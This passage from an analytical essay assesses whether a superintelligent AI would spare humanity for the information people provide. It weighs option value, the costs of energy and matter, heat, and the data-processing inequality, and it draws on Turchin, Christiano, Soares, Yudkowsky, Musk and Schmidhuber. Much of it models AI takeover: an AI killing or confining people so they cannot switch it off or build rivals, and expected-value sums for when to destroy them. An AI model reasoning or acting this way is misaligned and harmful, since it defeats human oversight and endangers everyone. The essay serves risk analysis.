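Institutions are harder to save in this way. A stock exchange, a civil service or a world religion depends on huge numbers of people, most of whom have never met. Ten thousand people can't hold a national election or run the supply chain for a modern computer chip. To observe how such institutions develop, the AI would have to keep a society large enough to contain them or simulate one. It would do so only if what it learned could affect its decisions. A paperclip maximizer, for example, can run its factories without understanding stock market crashes.

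### Whether a simulation only unpacks what is already known

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* dismisses simulation as "sterile" because a simulation only works out the implications of what a machine already knows. The paper compares this with the history of science, in which people learned much more once they relied less on abstract reasoning and more on observation.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality gives this claim some support. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss it as one of several results in information theory that seem to conflict with what AI systems actually do. Let W be whatever the AI wants to know about, let X be all its data about W, and let Y be anything it computes from X, with or without the help of random numbers. Then:

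I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that processing the data can't add to the information they contain about the world.

Suppose the AI wants to know whether a certain rumour would cause a panic. Both answers seem equally likely, so it lacks one bit of information. It could settle the question by spreading the rumour once in a real city. Its records of past rumours point to the right answer 75% of the time, which gives it about 0.19 bits. If it builds a simulated city from those records and spreads the rumour there a million times, the results can't provide more than 0.19 bits or make it right more than 75% of the time, because every run repeats whatever errors the records contain. In Blackwell's terms, the simulation is at best as good as the records and may be a garbled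 version of them.

This supports premise 3, but only for questions that the records leave open. If the records already determine the answer, an ideal reasoner knows it and needs neither a simulation nor people. Otherwise, it has to observe something new, but the inequality doesn't imply that the observation has to come from people or that the answer is worth having.

Mutual information also does not account for the computation needed to draw conclusions. Anybody who knows the number 10,403 has, in this sense, complete information about its prime factors, 101 and 103. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing by working them out, but any machine that could be built would have limited computing power and would learn something.

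### What self-play can and cannot teach

The best-known example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it started from random moves, knowing only the rules, and within 24 hours played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. The rules and the training program are short, so by classical measures of information AlphaZero learned almost nothing. But Finzi and colleagues point out that it ended up with megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

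They propose a measure that counts this knowledge, which they call epiplexity. Take all the programs that can predict some data X within a given time limit, and find the program P that makes this sum as small as possible:

|P| + E[log<sub>2</sub>(1/P(X))]

The first term, epiplexity, is the length of the program in bits, and it measures how much structure an observer with this time limit can find in the data. The second term is the number of bits still needed, on average, to describe the data with the program's help, and it measures what still looks random to that observer. A faster observer may find structure in data that looks random to a slower one. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes an earlier measure, predictive V-information, which also allows computation to create usable information.

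Finzi and colleagues tested their measure on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. The models quickly learned everything there was to learn under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54 they kept improving with longer training, because that rule produces moving patterns that collide in partly predictable ways. So a simulation can teach a limited agent a lot or nothing, depending on the system. A human society is probably most like rule 54, since it is neither simple nor entirely random, but nobody has measured this.

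A limit of self-play that matters more for the preservation argument is that its lessons apply to the rules it started from. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by leaving the choice of rules open. One model wrote short programs, and a second learned to predict their output. The first earned a reward for programs at the edge of what the second could learn. Neither model trained on text, images or recordings, although the researchers used some text and DNA to choose the training settings.

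The second model nevertheless got steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and melodies as training went on. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that it had learned universal structure, such as copying and repetition, which appears in almost any data. They contrast this with contingent information, the particular facts about one world, which they say a model can get only by interacting with that world. Their largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the experiment shows little about how much larger models could learn this way. But a model of any size would be unable to learn a particular fact, such as the name of the glassblower's first teacher, from self-play alone.

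Language models that set themselves problems, solve them and grade the answers also tend to stop improving. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, review systems of this kind that peaked after a few rounds. In one, the model began setting trivial problems whose answer was just the input. They argue that a system with no data, or a fixed set of data, will eventually run out of new information and must then seek it outside itself.

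This is good evidence that a learning machine needs a world to learn from, but that world doesn't have to contain people. Liu and colleagues mention documents and interactive environments as possible sources. A laboratory or a mine would often be more useful to a paperclip maximizer.

### The worry about models trained on generated data

Defenders of the preservation argument sometimes reason that if a language model gets worse when trained on another model's output, an AI that replaced people with simulated people might gradually lose accurate knowledge of what people were like. This seemed a serious problem in 2024. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) widely publicized the effect, which it called model collapse.

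The mechanism resembles the problem with small samples. Suppose a trait occurs once in 10,000 people, and a model generates 10,000 imaginary people for its successor to learn from. There is a 37% chance that none of them has the trait. If none does, a successor trained only on them can't recover the trait, so losses add up over generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the effect mainly to this gradual loss of information about the real data.

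Later work has made the warning much narrower. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the idea, considers a simple model in which collapse is certain to happen eventually. The expected number of generations before collapse grows in proportion to the number of examples in each generation, so total collapse would take a very long time with very large datasets, although rare cases can disappear sooner. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when researchers kept the real data and added generated data to it. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learns only from stable sources.

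Checking the generated data can also help. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) identifies conditions under which a model improves when retrained on its own output after a verifier has filtered it, though much depends on how biased and how selective the verifier is. But *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) notes that errors from early generations can persist through later ones, and mentions fresh real data as one remedy.

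An AI that had studied this research would keep its original records of humanity and go back to them whenever its simulations seemed to drift. It would need new data from living people only to track how they were changing.

### Scanning people and simulating them

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander predicts that a superintelligence with curiosity as its goal would scan all humans and then vaporize the originals as unnecessary and inconvenient. It would use the scans to run many crude simulations, and perhaps a few detailed ones, until it understood the general principles of intelligent life and lost interest. He suspects that most of the simulated people would be as simple as the citizens in the game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic.

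Alexander offers this as a guess. Its weakness is that the AI can learn which details it can safely leave out of simulated people only by comparing its simulations with how real people behave. Detailed simulations avoid this problem but may use a lot of power. A living brain runs on about 20 watts, so an AI that couldn't simulate one as efficiently might need less power to keep real people than to simulate them, at least for a while.

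An AI might not need to know most of what it hoped to learn from people before it could simulate them accurately, contrary to the argument mentioned earlier. AlphaZero began with a page of rules and worked out the strategy for itself. Similarly, an AI that understood how individual brains work, from scans and a modest number of living people, might be able to work out how millions of people would behave together.

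An AI that simulated humanity couldn't expect to reproduce the actual future. In chaotic systems, tiny errors in the starting point grow until the prediction is useless. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer of such a system can learn how often it ends up in each kind of state. A simulated humanity might therefore show how often societies like ours go to war, but not whether ours would have gone to war in 2090.

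For most purposes, an AI wouldn't need to know what humanity's actual future would have been. A new theorem or a better engine is just as useful whether or not real people would have thought of it. Facts about what particular people will do matter mainly to someone who has to deal with them, and an AI that had eliminated humanity would no longer have to. Real human history would be worth more than a simulated one chiefly if the AI used it as evidence about something else that it couldn't observe.

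### Humans as evidence about aliens

The strongest reason for a superintelligence to study humanity is probably to learn how aliens might behave. The people who first argued this in online discussions added that human history would be irreplaceable if lost. Their critics answered that the machine would have better things to study. If AIs generally replace the species that build them, anything the machine meets in space will be another AI. It could build many kinds of AI and experiment on them, whereas human history happened only once. Animals would provide further evidence about evolution, and the machine could design organisms to test its theories.

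The two sides are partly answering different questions. The machine could learn from artificial rivals how an AI with a given goal behaves, but not which goals evolved creatures tend to give their AIs. Humanity is the only known case that bears directly on that, and it is a single case however many people it contains. If the machine is estimating what proportion of civilizations build AIs that cooperate with strangers, a sample of one has a standard error of up to 50 percentage points. Watching the same civilization for another million years would add detail about that case but would not increase the sample size.

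The events most relevant to a machine trying to understand how a species comes to build an AI happened before the machine existed. They include human evolution, political and commercial history, and the work of the laboratories that built it. People living alongside the machine would be a worse guide than earlier people to species that had not yet built such a machine, unless it hid from them completely.

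One critic thought that a single generation of living people would provide more than enough data. The original proponent replied that it would be difficult to exhaust what humans could reveal. But even if there is always more to learn from humans, continuing to study them may not be worth the effort. Each further year of study would probably yield fewer insights that the machine could act on, while the same resources would remain just as useful for other things, including studying the aliens' likely AIs.

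## Option value and the cost of leaving humanity in place

An AI that had no use for people now might be unsure whether it would have one later. If it killed everyone, it could not easily bring them back, but if it left them alive, it could still kill them later. This gives it some reason to wait. Defenders of the preservation argument use this point to support its fourth premise, that the information is worth more to the AI than the cost and risk of leaving humanity in place.

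### Why it can pay to wait

Option value is the extra worth of a choice that an agent can still change after learning more. Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a wild valley. If it waits, it can still build the dam later, but once it builds the dam, it can't get the valley back. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a planner who expects to learn more about the valley's worth should count the loss of this choice as a cost of building. This holds even for a planner who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about the average outcome, so it also applies to a paperclip maximizer.

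Suppose an AI would gain 10 units of whatever it values by destroying humanity now and putting the Earth to other uses. It thinks living people have a 5% chance of turning out to be worth 50 units to it, and would otherwise be worth nothing. If it had to decide once and for all, it would destroy them, because keeping them has an expected value of only 2.5 units.

Now suppose it can find out which is true by waiting, which costs 1 unit. If people are worth 50, it keeps them. If they are worth nothing, it destroys them and gets its 10 units then. The expected result of waiting is:

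0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 11

That is more than 10, so the AI waits. Being able to change its mind gives it a 5% chance of gaining an extra 40 units, which is worth 2 units, twice what it loses by waiting. The reasoning is the same as for the ore survey, except that the AI gives up time to get the information. This protects people only weakly, because in 95% of cases the AI still destroys them later.

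Turchin makes this argument to the AI directly. He says its understanding of the world will keep changing, so its opinion of how useful people are will probably change too. He advises it to put off every irreversible act until it has finished improving itself or has a complete model of the universe, whichever comes first. He adds that deciding whether people are worth keeping might take more computing power than the AI could gain by using their atoms. A young AI might therefore do better to leave them alone and reconsider once it had the resources of a galaxy.

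Miller and colleagues make a similar argument in their letter. They point out that a machine that plans to turn planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows today. Chakrabarti extends the argument from humanity to the whole living world that sustains it.

The AI might equally discover new reasons to get rid of people. Yudkowsky and Soares claim on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website that an AI would have far more reasons not to preserve humanity than to preserve it. But that does not show that the AI should act at once. As Turchin points out, only an AI that has spared people can still act on the reasons it discovers later, whether those are reasons to kill them or to spare them.

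This is a good answer as long as waiting leaves the AI's other options open. If people used the time to switch it off, the AI would lose all its options.

### Cheaper ways to keep the option open

The example gave the AI only two choices. Suppose it can also make a record of humanity for 0.1 units, and that the record would retain 90% of the 50 units if people turned out to matter. Destroying humanity now and keeping the record yields:

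10 + 0.05 × 45 − 0.1 = 12.15

This is better than waiting, because the AI gets the Earth's resources for certain and can still get 45 units from the record if people turn out to matter. Waiting would have forced it to choose between using the Earth and keeping the people.

In this example, waiting would again be better if the record retained less than 44% of the value. A good record could retain much more than that for questions about the past, but it might lack the details needed for uses the AI hasn't thought of yet, which option value also includes.

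The letters also raise the possibility of the AI destroying humanity and bringing it back later. Miller and colleagues warn that this might take more resources than preserving people, and Chakrabarti repeats the warning. However, the AI would have to spend resources on preservation whatever happened, and would spend them on restoration only if it found that it needed people. With the same numbers, and ignoring the small amount needed for a record, waiting is better only if restoring humanity would take more than 30 units, 30 times what waiting takes.

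The AI would also have to be fairly confident that restoration would work. Even if restoration required no resources, it would need at least a 40% chance of success to be as good as waiting. Both letters therefore ask the AI to make sure it has the restoration technology before it kills anyone. They add that restored people would be less inclined to trust the AI. This is true, but it matters only if the AI needs their trust.

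Turchin's argument for waiting depends on extinction being irreversible, so his fallback request that an AI scan people before killing them weakens it. He also suggests that an AI that must use the Earth to get started in space could rebuild the planet later, when matter was easier to obtain.

A critic of Miller and colleagues' letter pointed out that it gives no figures for the cost of keeping eight billion people. The critic argued that if the AI wanted to keep humans in case it found a use for them later, a few thousand would be enough, just as conserving sloths doesn't require a billion of them.

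The economist Martin Weitzman's work on which species to save, published in 1998, helps to explain why numbers matter so little here. He compared the problem to loading Noah's ark, which has limited room, and proposed ranking each species by:

(D + U) × ΔP / C

D is how distinctive the species is compared with the others that might survive, U is how useful or enjoyable it is in itself, ΔP is how much a place on the ark improves its chance of survival, and C is the cost of that place. Humanity does well under this rule because it has no close relative that builds computers and is the only species known to have produced an AI.

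But distinctiveness depends on what the AI has already preserved. Suppose that 10,000 people would retain 90% of what the AI might want from humanity, and that the resources needed to preserve people are proportional to their number. The first 10,000 would then provide nine times as much value as everyone else while using about one 800,000th of the resources, which is about seven million times as much value per unit of resources. The AI might still preserve everyone else if it had plenty of resources, but it would have to justify doing so by the remaining 10% of the value.

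### How long the AI would wait

An option to wait is worth something only while there is more to learn. In the example, the AI waits as long as it sees more than a 2.5% chance that people will turn out to be worth 50 units, because at 2.5% the expected gain equals the cost of 1 unit. Suppose it waits once, learns a good deal but not everything, and lowers its estimate from 5% to 2%. The expected gain from waiting again is 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 units, which is less than the cost, so the AI stops waiting.

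One reader answered Miller and colleagues' letter in the role of a machine that wants only to make squiggles. The machine says it would probably keep people around in some form while it was unsure, since this would take few resources. But its top priority would be to work out the best strategy, and once it had resolved its uncertainty, people would survive only if there was some more definite reason why they helped it make squiggles.

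Turchin's condition that the AI should first finish improving itself therefore might not delay the AI for long. If it could reach the limits of its own design in a few years, it could soon judge well what people could still offer. A complete model of the universe would take longer, but the AI could be nearly certain about humanity without one.

On the other hand, if the AI gave up almost nothing by waiting, it would wait even when it was nearly certain that it would never find people valuable. If waiting meant giving up 0.0001 units instead of 1, it would wait as long as it saw more than a 0.00025% chance of finding them valuable. So how long it leaves humanity in place depends on how much it would give up by doing so.

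### The Earth's matter

Turchin allows ten tonnes of space station per person, which is optimistic by present standards. By his own figures, the International Space Station has 50 tonnes for each of its six occupants, though he expects an AI to build more efficiently. The difference hardly matters, because even at 50 tonnes each, eight billion people would need only 400 billion tonnes, less than a ten-billionth of the Earth's mass.

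But that is what it would take to move people off the Earth. Leaving humanity in place means leaving the Earth in place too, and Turchin estimates that the Earth makes up half of the solid matter an AI could easily reach in the inner solar system. He accepts that if the AI were in a rush to build a Dyson sphere, a swarm or shell of solar collectors around the Sun, "the Earth as a planet is doomed". He says even a benevolent AI might hurry if it wanted to do as much good as possible before the universe ran down.

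He hopes that gravity would give the AI a reason to mine asteroids instead, because lifting ore from a planet takes far more energy. This would probably protect the Earth at first. It wouldn't do much to deter an AI that had already built most of its collectors, since taking the entire planet apart would use only about a week of the Sun's output.

*On Eating the Sun* considers a much larger source of matter, the Sun, which contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth. An ideal computer's mass and energy limit both its speed and its memory. An AI that could take the Sun apart would gain little by also using the Earth, which has about 1/330,000 of the Sun's mass. But to leave people in place, it would have to either leave the Sun burning or provide the Earth with light in some other way.

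### A little sunlight

Even if the AI left both the Earth and the Sun whole, it might want all the Sun's light. The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius, and sunlight at the Earth's distance d spreads over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share of the light is therefore:

πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup>)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

An AI could leave a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth and lose less than a billionth of its energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that the smallness of this loss would not give a superintelligence a reason to accept it. He is replying to some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, who conclude that superintelligences would have no reason to bother the Earth. He points out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170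 billion fortune is about $77, and that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he is rich. Arnault might spend $77 on something, but mainly because he wanted it.

Yudkowsky insists that this is a narrow point. He objects to inferring that an AI would do something just because it would use few resources, since that leaves out any reason for the AI to give up even a little. He isn't claiming that Arnault never gives money away, or that a superintelligence that cared about people would refuse them sunlight.

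The preservation argument gives the AI a reason to leave people their sunlight, because they would provide information in return. Yudkowsky replied to a similar proposal that a trade also requires the buyer to have no better alternative. To sell Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77, you need him to value it at more than $77 and be unable to get one for less elsewhere.

People who expect trade to protect humanity often cite the law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. If each country wants 30 of both, trading reduces Freedonia's work from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania's from 50 to 45. But the law assumes that both sides continue to exist and keep their land. Comparative advantage did not save horses after cars arrived, because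 a horse's work was no longer always worth the price of its hay.

The information people produce would justify keeping them only if it were worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the same sunlight. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, several thousand times the power humanity uses today. A superintelligence could run a great many computers and laboratories on that power.

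An AI that did want living people could keep them in a habitat, which would take less energy than leaving them on the Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone. That is around 1/200,000 of the light that reaches the Earth. Growing food and maintaining the habitat would take much more, but probably still far less than lighting an entire planet, most of which is ocean. So the information would have to be worth the extra energy used by leaving people on the Earth, as well as the energy needed to keep them alive.

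All of this assumes that the AI would want more energy without limit. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect that. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and troubled nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. An AI with many goals would want unlimited energy if even one of them always benefited from a little more. Even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a hard-working one to serve it. These arguments are plausible, but they make the dispute over sunlight depend partly on which AIs people will build and how those AIs will develop.

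### Delay and heat

Time may matter more than sunlight to an AI that is just starting out. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the energy stored in living things could speed up an AI's thinking, its engineering and its space probes. A faster start would let it reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant ones out of reach.

In a comment on the essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth fit for people would delay an AI by about a month rather than a year, and that killing everyone would gain it between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. If a year's delay would lose the AI one billionth of everything it could ever reach, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 12 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

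Turchin points out that an AI that had colonized half the galaxy would have little to gain from the Earth's matter, and the same is true of the Earth's sunlight. But delay doesn't become relatively less important as the AI grows, because a month lost at the beginning holds up everything that comes afterwards.

Much of the delay would come from having to build industry more carefully. Christiano thinks that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat with its by-products, and he considers this both a more important danger than a Dyson sphere and a more plausible one. Heat shows why it would be hard to avoid. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space. The radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so if machines add a fraction *f* to the heat that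 the Earth absorbs from sunlight, its average temperature of about 288 kelvins rises to roughly:

288 × (1 + *f*)<sup>1/4</sup>

| Machine heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Approximate average temperature |
|---|---|
| None | 15 °C |
| 1% | 16 °C |
| 10% | 22 °C |
| 100% | 69 °C |

This simple estimate ignores changes in clouds, ice and water vapour, which could make the warming worse. Humans use energy at about 1/6,000 of the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight, so direct heating is now negligible. But if machines started from that level and doubled their energy use every year, they would pass 10% of absorbed sunlight within ten years and 100% within thirteen. Using clean energy sources such as fusion would not prevent this heating.

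The AI could move its industry into space, and sparing people would then set the AI back only by the delay from moving. Christiano offers a month as a guess for this delay, and suggests that people who expect much faster technological change should put it at hours or days.

### People as a threat

People left in place could also resist the AI. Turchin thinks this risk would matter far more to a young AI than the use of their atoms, because being switched off would be around a billion times worse for it than doing without those atoms. He nevertheless argues that killing people would be a bad way for the AI to protect itself. An attempt at mass killing would provoke the resistance the AI was trying to prevent, and if the attempt succeeded while the AI still depended on human-run power stations, it would lose its electricity. By the time the AI could manage alone, perhaps as a cloud of tiny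 robots in the ocean, no human weapon could destroy it. The period in which people were both dangerous and dispensable would therefore be very short, or might never occur.

This is a reasonable argument about weapons, but it doesn't cover the risk that people would build a rival superintelligence. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to destroy people than to protect everything it built from such a rival. Watching people closely enough to stop them from building one would also be harder, because they would try to evade the surveillance.

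Even a small risk can outweigh the AI's other losses from leaving humanity in place. Suppose that if people were left unguarded, there was a one-in-a-million chance that a rival would take half of the AI's resources. The expected loss would be 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> of those resources, over 1,000 times what the AI would lose by giving up the Earth's sunlight. An AI that saw any such risk would be careless to leave people entirely alone, however little space they took up.

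The AI might guard humans instead. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay suggested assigning several superintelligent AI police to each person, which would use little energy compared with the person's body. Even if the guards used ten times as much energy as everyone's bodies combined, they would take only about 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> of the Sun's output. Christiano likewise thinks that a fairly advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

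People would probably be a manageable risk for a mature superintelligence. A weaker AI that had just seized power and had few machines to spare would find it much harder to guard everyone. It would also have the most to learn from people at that stage, so its reasons to keep them and its reasons to kill them would be strongest at about the same time.

The critic who thought a few thousand people would be enough also saw people on Earth as a security risk to the AI. They can survive and multiply with little more than clean water, shelter and food, while machines need long supply chains that saboteurs can cut. Moving people to a space station, where the AI could control the life support, would remove most of the danger and free the Earth for other uses. An AI worried about rebellion would therefore have a further reason not to leave humanity in place.

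### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano is hopeful because the AI would gain so little by killing people. If it would gain at most a billionth more resources, even a tiny preference about whether people survive would determine whether it killed them. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend more than that on many things, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI whose preferences came from a messy training process might easily end up caring a little about the civilization that made it.

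Soares accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he doubts this would save actual people. He compares such an AI to humans who set out to preserve nature and end up changing it, perhaps to prevent wild animals from suffering. The AI could similarly replace people with a version that suited its tastes better. He thinks making an AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as giving it good values altogether.

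Christiano, Soares and Yudkowsky disagree less about an AI that doesn't care about people at all, which is the case Soares and Yudkowsky set out to discuss. Christiano agrees that such an AI might kill people for their resources, but he thinks other routes to the same result are more likely. A weak AI might kill many people while taking over. Rival AIs might be at war, and a lead of a few days could then decide which of them got most of the resources, even though the AIs as a group would gain almost nothing from hurrying. Or an AI might have a slight preference that conflicted with keeping people alive, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre.

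Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly predicts that large fractions of people would die but that literal extinction is unlikely, though it calls the subject very speculative. These estimates give little support to the preservation argument because they depend largely on the AI's concern for humans, trade and how any conflict unfolds, and much less on the AI's need for information.

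Christiano's arithmetic supports the argument more than his forecast does. If keeping a civilization on Earth took only a billionth of a mature AI's resources, the information gained would not have to be very valuable to justify this. But it would have to be worth at least that billionth more than what the AI could learn from good records and a few thousand people in a space station. The AI would also have to have no slight preference or worry that tipped the balance the other way.

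## Curiosity as an AI's final goal

Unlike a paperclip maximizer, an AI that wanted to learn for its own sake might preserve humanity to find out, for example, how a dialect changes over three centuries. Whether it would do so depends on what counts as learning for that AI and what else there is to learn.

### Musk's proposal

When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said its purpose was to understand the universe. In *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, Shin (2023) reports Musk's view that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Musk argued that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence. He thought that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity.

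Musk preferred making an AI curious to teaching it morality. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes his reasons. One was that somebody would have to decide whose morality to teach. Musk also feared that an AI that learns what good behaviour is learns what its opposite is too, so a small error could make it do the opposite of what it was taught. This is called the Waluigi effect, after the evil counterpart of the video game character Luigi. Alexander doubts that it happens much, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT very hard to oppose Nazism and he has never seen it flip into praising Hitler. If the effect were real, it would threaten Musk's plan too, because an AI trained to be curious might flip into preferring moon rocks to cities.

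Musk has a separate reason for wanting the AI to seek truth. He thinks that an AI forced to believe or say false things will reason its way to terrible conclusions. His usual example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to take astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it, and decides to deliver them dead. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead reads the story as one in which HAL did what its orders literally required and not what anyone wanted. On that reading, HAL has the same fault as the paperclip maximizer, and making it honest wouldn't fix that.

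Musk has since kept the central claim and added to it. In November 2025, he told the investor Nikhil Kamath, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that an AI should value truth, beauty and curiosity. He found beauty hard to define but said "you know it when you see it". In January 2026, he said on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis that curiosity would "foster any form of sentience". This claim is broader than his 2023 claim but not obviously more comforting, since the sentient beings might not be human.

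Musk gave his fullest version of this argument in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI can't understand the universe unless it is curious and continues to exist, so it will want intelligence to spread, last and take many forms, and will also want to know where humanity is going. Patel objected that people are trying to understand the universe too, yet they aren't helping chimpanzees expand. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had instead set aside protected areas for them. When Patel asked whether that was the best people could hope for, Musk said that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would care about expanding human civilization, and that he would make a point of telling it to.

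That last remark changes the proposal, because curiosity was supposed to protect people without anyone having to make the AI care about them. If Grok needs to be told to care about humanity, at least some of the protection comes from that instruction. By December 2026 Musk had moved further from his original position. According to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), he told Tablet magazine that he wanted to give AI American values such as freedom of thought, while acknowledging that the rest of the world doesn't share them all. In 2023 he had objected to programming morality into an AI because people disagree about values.

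Musk has also made an argument that doesn't involve curiosity. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion* reports his claim that AI is in effect a "neurotransmitter tonnage maximizer", which Gizmodo takes to mean that it maximizes the total amount of conscious human experience. On this argument, an AI that planned far enough ahead would try to raise the birth rate and spread humanity to the stars, and one that didn't couldn't afford its computing. But this pressure would last only as long as the AI depended on people for money. Taken literally, maximizing neurotransmitter tonnage is also about as strange a goal as maximizing paperclips, and an AI could achieve it without people, since producing the chemicals in vats would be cheaper.

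### Schmidhuber's fascinated machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, and he expects future AIs to be curious whether or not anybody chooses curiosity as a safety measure. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicts that AIs will be "super interested in us" as long as they don't understand life and civilization. In his Scientific American essay, *Falling Walls*, he predicts that some AIs will stay fascinated with life at least until they fully understand it, but that most will care more about the opportunities for robots in space. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said of life, "Once they understand it, they lose interest," and he expects other AIs to then be their most interesting source of information.

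Schmidhuber thinks that in the long run people would be protected by the AIs' lack of interest in them. He told The Hindu that people are much smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them. In his view, people should fear those who share their goals and have to compete for them, and AIs would mostly compete with other AIs, far from Earth, where there is vastly more sunlight.

Musk expects people to be safe because AIs will find them interesting, whereas Schmidhuber expects them to be safe once AIs lose interest in them. Schmidhuber's comparison with frogs only weakly supports his view, because he concedes that people have accidentally wiped out many species. He also predicts that trillions of AIs with partly conflicting goals will expand in every direction and compete intensely for room. Lack of interest would protect the Earth only if none of the AIs able to reach it had a use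 for its matter, or if other AIs stopped those that did.

### What curiosity rewards

Schmidhuber has formalized this fading interest mathematically. A curiosity objective is a formal goal that rewards an agent for learning, not for how it uses what it learns. In his theory, as in the LessWrong essay on complexity preservation, learning means compressing what one has observed. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the whole history of science is a history of compression progress, in which Kepler, Newton and Einstein each compressed the observations further.

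The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves:

reward = L<sub>old</sub>(h) − L<sub>new</sub>(h)

Here h is everything the agent has observed so far, and L<sub>old</sub> and L<sub>new</sub> are the lengths of its description of h before and after its latest improvement. If the agent compresses 1,000 bits of observations to 800, its reward is 200. If it then compresses them to 790, its reward is only 10. The agent gets no reward for pure noise, because 1,000 random bits still take 1,000 bits to describe however long it studies them. It also gets none for a pattern it fully knows, because the description is already as short as possible.

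Both lengths are measured on the same observations, so the rewards from any fixed set of data eventually run out. If the shortest possible description in this example is 780 bits, the agent can never earn more than 220 from it. It also can't earn more by forgetting what it learned and learning it again, provided that a longer description counts as a negative reward. A record of humanity can therefore provide only a limited reward, while living people keep adding observations. This favours keeping people alive, but only as long as the new observations contain regularities that the agent hasn't already found. Once it predicts people as well as possible, whatever remains unpredictable about them is noise and earns it no reward.

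A cruder objective rewards surprise, measured as −log<sub>2</sub> P(x), where P(x) is the probability the agent had assigned to what it observed. Every toss of a fair coin earns this agent 1 bit, however many tosses it has seen. A screen of 1,000 random black and white dots earns it 1,000 bits each time the dots change, so a television showing static could reward the agent more than a city would. Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated this problem in practice in 2018. They placed agents that were rewarded for prediction errors in a maze, and adding a television with unpredictable pictures drastically slowed the agents' learning.

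Laurent Orseau designed a more careful kind of curious agent. His knowledge-seeking agents, introduced in 2011, give a probability to every world that a computer program could describe, and act so as to find out which one they are in. The first version looked for observations it thought improbable. This works if nothing happens by chance, because every surprise then rules out some possible worlds, but an agent of this kind could still get stuck on noise in a world with real randomness. In 2013 Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter solved the problem by rewarding the change in the agent's beliefs instead:

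gain = Σ<sub>i</sub> P(w<sub>i</sub> | x) × log<sub>2</sub> [P(w<sub>i</sub> | x) / P(w<sub>i</sub>)]

The w<sub>i</sub> are the possible worlds, and x is the new observation. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If it lands tails, the agent knows it is fair and gains 1 bit. If it lands heads, the probability of two heads rises only from 1/2 to 2/3, and the agent gains about 0.08 bits. Once the agent has seen tails, it gains nothing from further tosses, even though it still can't predict them.

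| What the agent observes | Reward for surprise | Compression progress | Knowledge gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock it can predict perfectly | None | None | None |
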